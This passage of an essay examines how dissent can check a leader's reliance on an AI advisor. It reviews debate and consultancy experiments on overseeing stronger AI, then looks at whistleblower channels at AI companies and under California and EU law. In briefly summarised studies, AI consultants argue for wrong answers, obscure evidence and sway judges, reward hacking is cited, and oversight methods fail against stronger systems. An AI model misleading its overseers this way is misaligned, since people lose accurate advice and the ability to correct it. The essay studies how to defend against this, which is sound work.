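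The Dissent Channel has some protection against flooding because only employees can use it and they must give their names. A short interview at intake would add more protection. A strict annual limit per person would be riskier. Arthur Purcell sent many messages, and a leader who stopped reading after the second might have missed a good one.

The last row of the table points to a different problem, which is that the leader may underestimate how often the advisor errs. If the advisor errs in 5 percent of decisions but the leader believes the figure is 1 percent, he will put the chance of error after a dissent at 9 percent when it is 34 percent. He needs an estimate of the error rate from someone other than the advisor or its supplier, such as staff who compare the advisor's past forecasts with what happened.

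### Does an opposing voice help?

A leader who hears from both the advisor and a dissenter has to judge between two parties who may each know more than he does. AI researchers study a similar problem, because people increasingly have to supervise systems with more expertise than their own. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less expert judge. Researchers often compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it.

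Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were skeptical of them. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while with a single AI advisor it fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. In the 140 sessions where a judge began with the right answer and the single advisor argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. Debate's advantage was clear for the mainstream judges, but for the skeptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

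The newest large test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). It collected judgments from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, which still left more than four in ten judgments wrong. After a consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be random variation. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to that level.

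Combining several people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. A leader who receives a dissent might therefore do well to ask a few advisers for separate written opinions before calling a meeting.

Debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In the earlier research that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge. Without that information gap, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This is encouraging for a diplomat who has seen something the leader hasn't, but less so for a dispute like the one over Syria, where both sides already knew the main facts.

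The debaters in both experiments also took equal turns. An AI advisor could write far more than a human dissenter, and much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. A leader could limit both sides to the same length and let the dissenter answer the advisor's objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some evidence that a longer exchange helps. After an extra round of rebuttal, a deliberately weakened AI judge was nearly as accurate as a standard judge that had heard one turn fewer.

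A more capable advisor may make the problem worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews research in which AI consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. According to a review in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges also go wrong because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence, which is another reason to give the leader the original documents. Debate is only a partial remedy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

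AI argued both sides in the two large experiments, so it is still unclear whether a diplomat writing four pages could do as well against an AI as a second AI did.

### Existing routes for reporting faults in AI

Some protected routes for reporting faults in AI already exist, mainly for people who work for the companies that build it. OpenAI's employees and contractors can raise safety concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line". Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the compliance team reviews each concern with relevant experts and can take it to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The reviewers ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which is a more realistic test than whether everyone agrees. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For safety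 concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review is over.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). But AIWI found no appeal procedure and no commitment to report how the system performs.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to the board, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The quarterly update is worth copying, because it would let someone outside the Policy Planning Staff notice if dissents had stopped arriving or replies had stopped going out.

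All employees are protected when they report violations of the law, but for dangers that break no law, the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though the employee can also sue.

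The law doesn't cover contractors, who often test AI systems for safety. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that it also cover them and former employees, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. A bill in Congress would protect both groups nationwide, but it was still pending that month, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

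The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, opened its own reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). Anyone professionally connected to a provider under the office's authority can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which people can follow a report's progress and answer questions anonymously. This lets the office question the author of a report, which is often impossible with anonymous dissent. The office should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Legal protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, so confidentiality was the main safeguard for the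 first eight months.

Almost no public record exists of how often people use these routes. The EU and OpenAI do not appear to have published counts, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, according to CalMatters. The best available evidence is AIWI's review of six publicly named whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed in every case. These cases are a biased sample, as leaked dissent messages are, because someone who got a good answer internally had little reason to go public.

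Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, warning that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate a serious security incident, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI replied that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and a colleague who can't tell either may decide not to report a fault.

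None of these routes would much help a diplomat who thinks the Secretary relies on a faulty chatbot. The diplomat doesn't work for the company that made it, and she may be worried about a misleading summary rather than a broken law or a catastrophe. If the fault affects a particular policy, she can write a dissent message about that policy, but no office in the State Department appears to have a clear duty to investigate the chatbot's advice in general.

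### Nobody below may know that the AI is wrong

A bypass channel is useful only if someone below the leader can recognize a mistake. An advisor that has processed every cable may know more than any single officer, and its errors may lie in forecasts that nobody can check until it is too late. In the earlier example, if staff dissented from 3 percent of decisions both when the advisor was right and when it was wrong, the leader would learn nothing from a dissent, because the chance of error would still be 5 percent.

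But a dissenter doesn't have to know more than the advisor about everything. The economic officer may not know how the advisor forecasts the effect of sanctions, but still know that local importers are already evading them through companies owned by the ruling party. If the advisor's conclusion depends on those importers going out of business, this fact alone is enough to reopen the question. Independent sources of fact matter because the officer has to be in the country to learn this.

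The objection is much stronger when the advisor's forecast rests on thousands of small indications and no single fact would refute it. The best response is probably to test the advisor regularly, without waiting for someone to suspect an error. A small team could answer a sample of the same questions without AI, and the department could later compare both sets of answers with what happened. Without this independent record, the leader could not know whether the advisor did better than the team. If it did better year after year, he would be right to give dissent less weight.

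### The leader may ask the AI to judge the dissent

No procedure can stop a leader from asking a chatbot whether a dissent message is right. The answer might be useful, since a chatbot can find an outdated figure or a misquoted treaty in seconds, but the leader would be asking the AI advisor to judge criticism of its own advice.

He could ask a different company's model, but models seem to share a preference for machine-written prose, and some judge better than others. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When copies of one model discussed a question as a panel, those in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted it. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better,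 and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

Rahman and colleagues got a more favorable result. AI judges that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. AI may therefore sometimes be suitable for assessing a dissent. A department that wants to use it this way could first test several models on declassified dissent messages, although the models may already have learned how those disputes turned out.

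Which model the leader asks may matter less than when he asks it. He could read the dissent message and write down what he thinks before consulting the AI. Staff would then send the AI's answer to the message's author, who could reply. Archer Blood had no such chance when Ambassador Farland privately criticized the Dhaka consulate's reporting to Kissinger. A leader who questions a chatbot alone can hear an equally damaging criticism of any dissent within seconds. These steps depend on the leader's cooperation, but a log of his questions and the AI's answers would at least let an inspector or a successor find out what it had told him.
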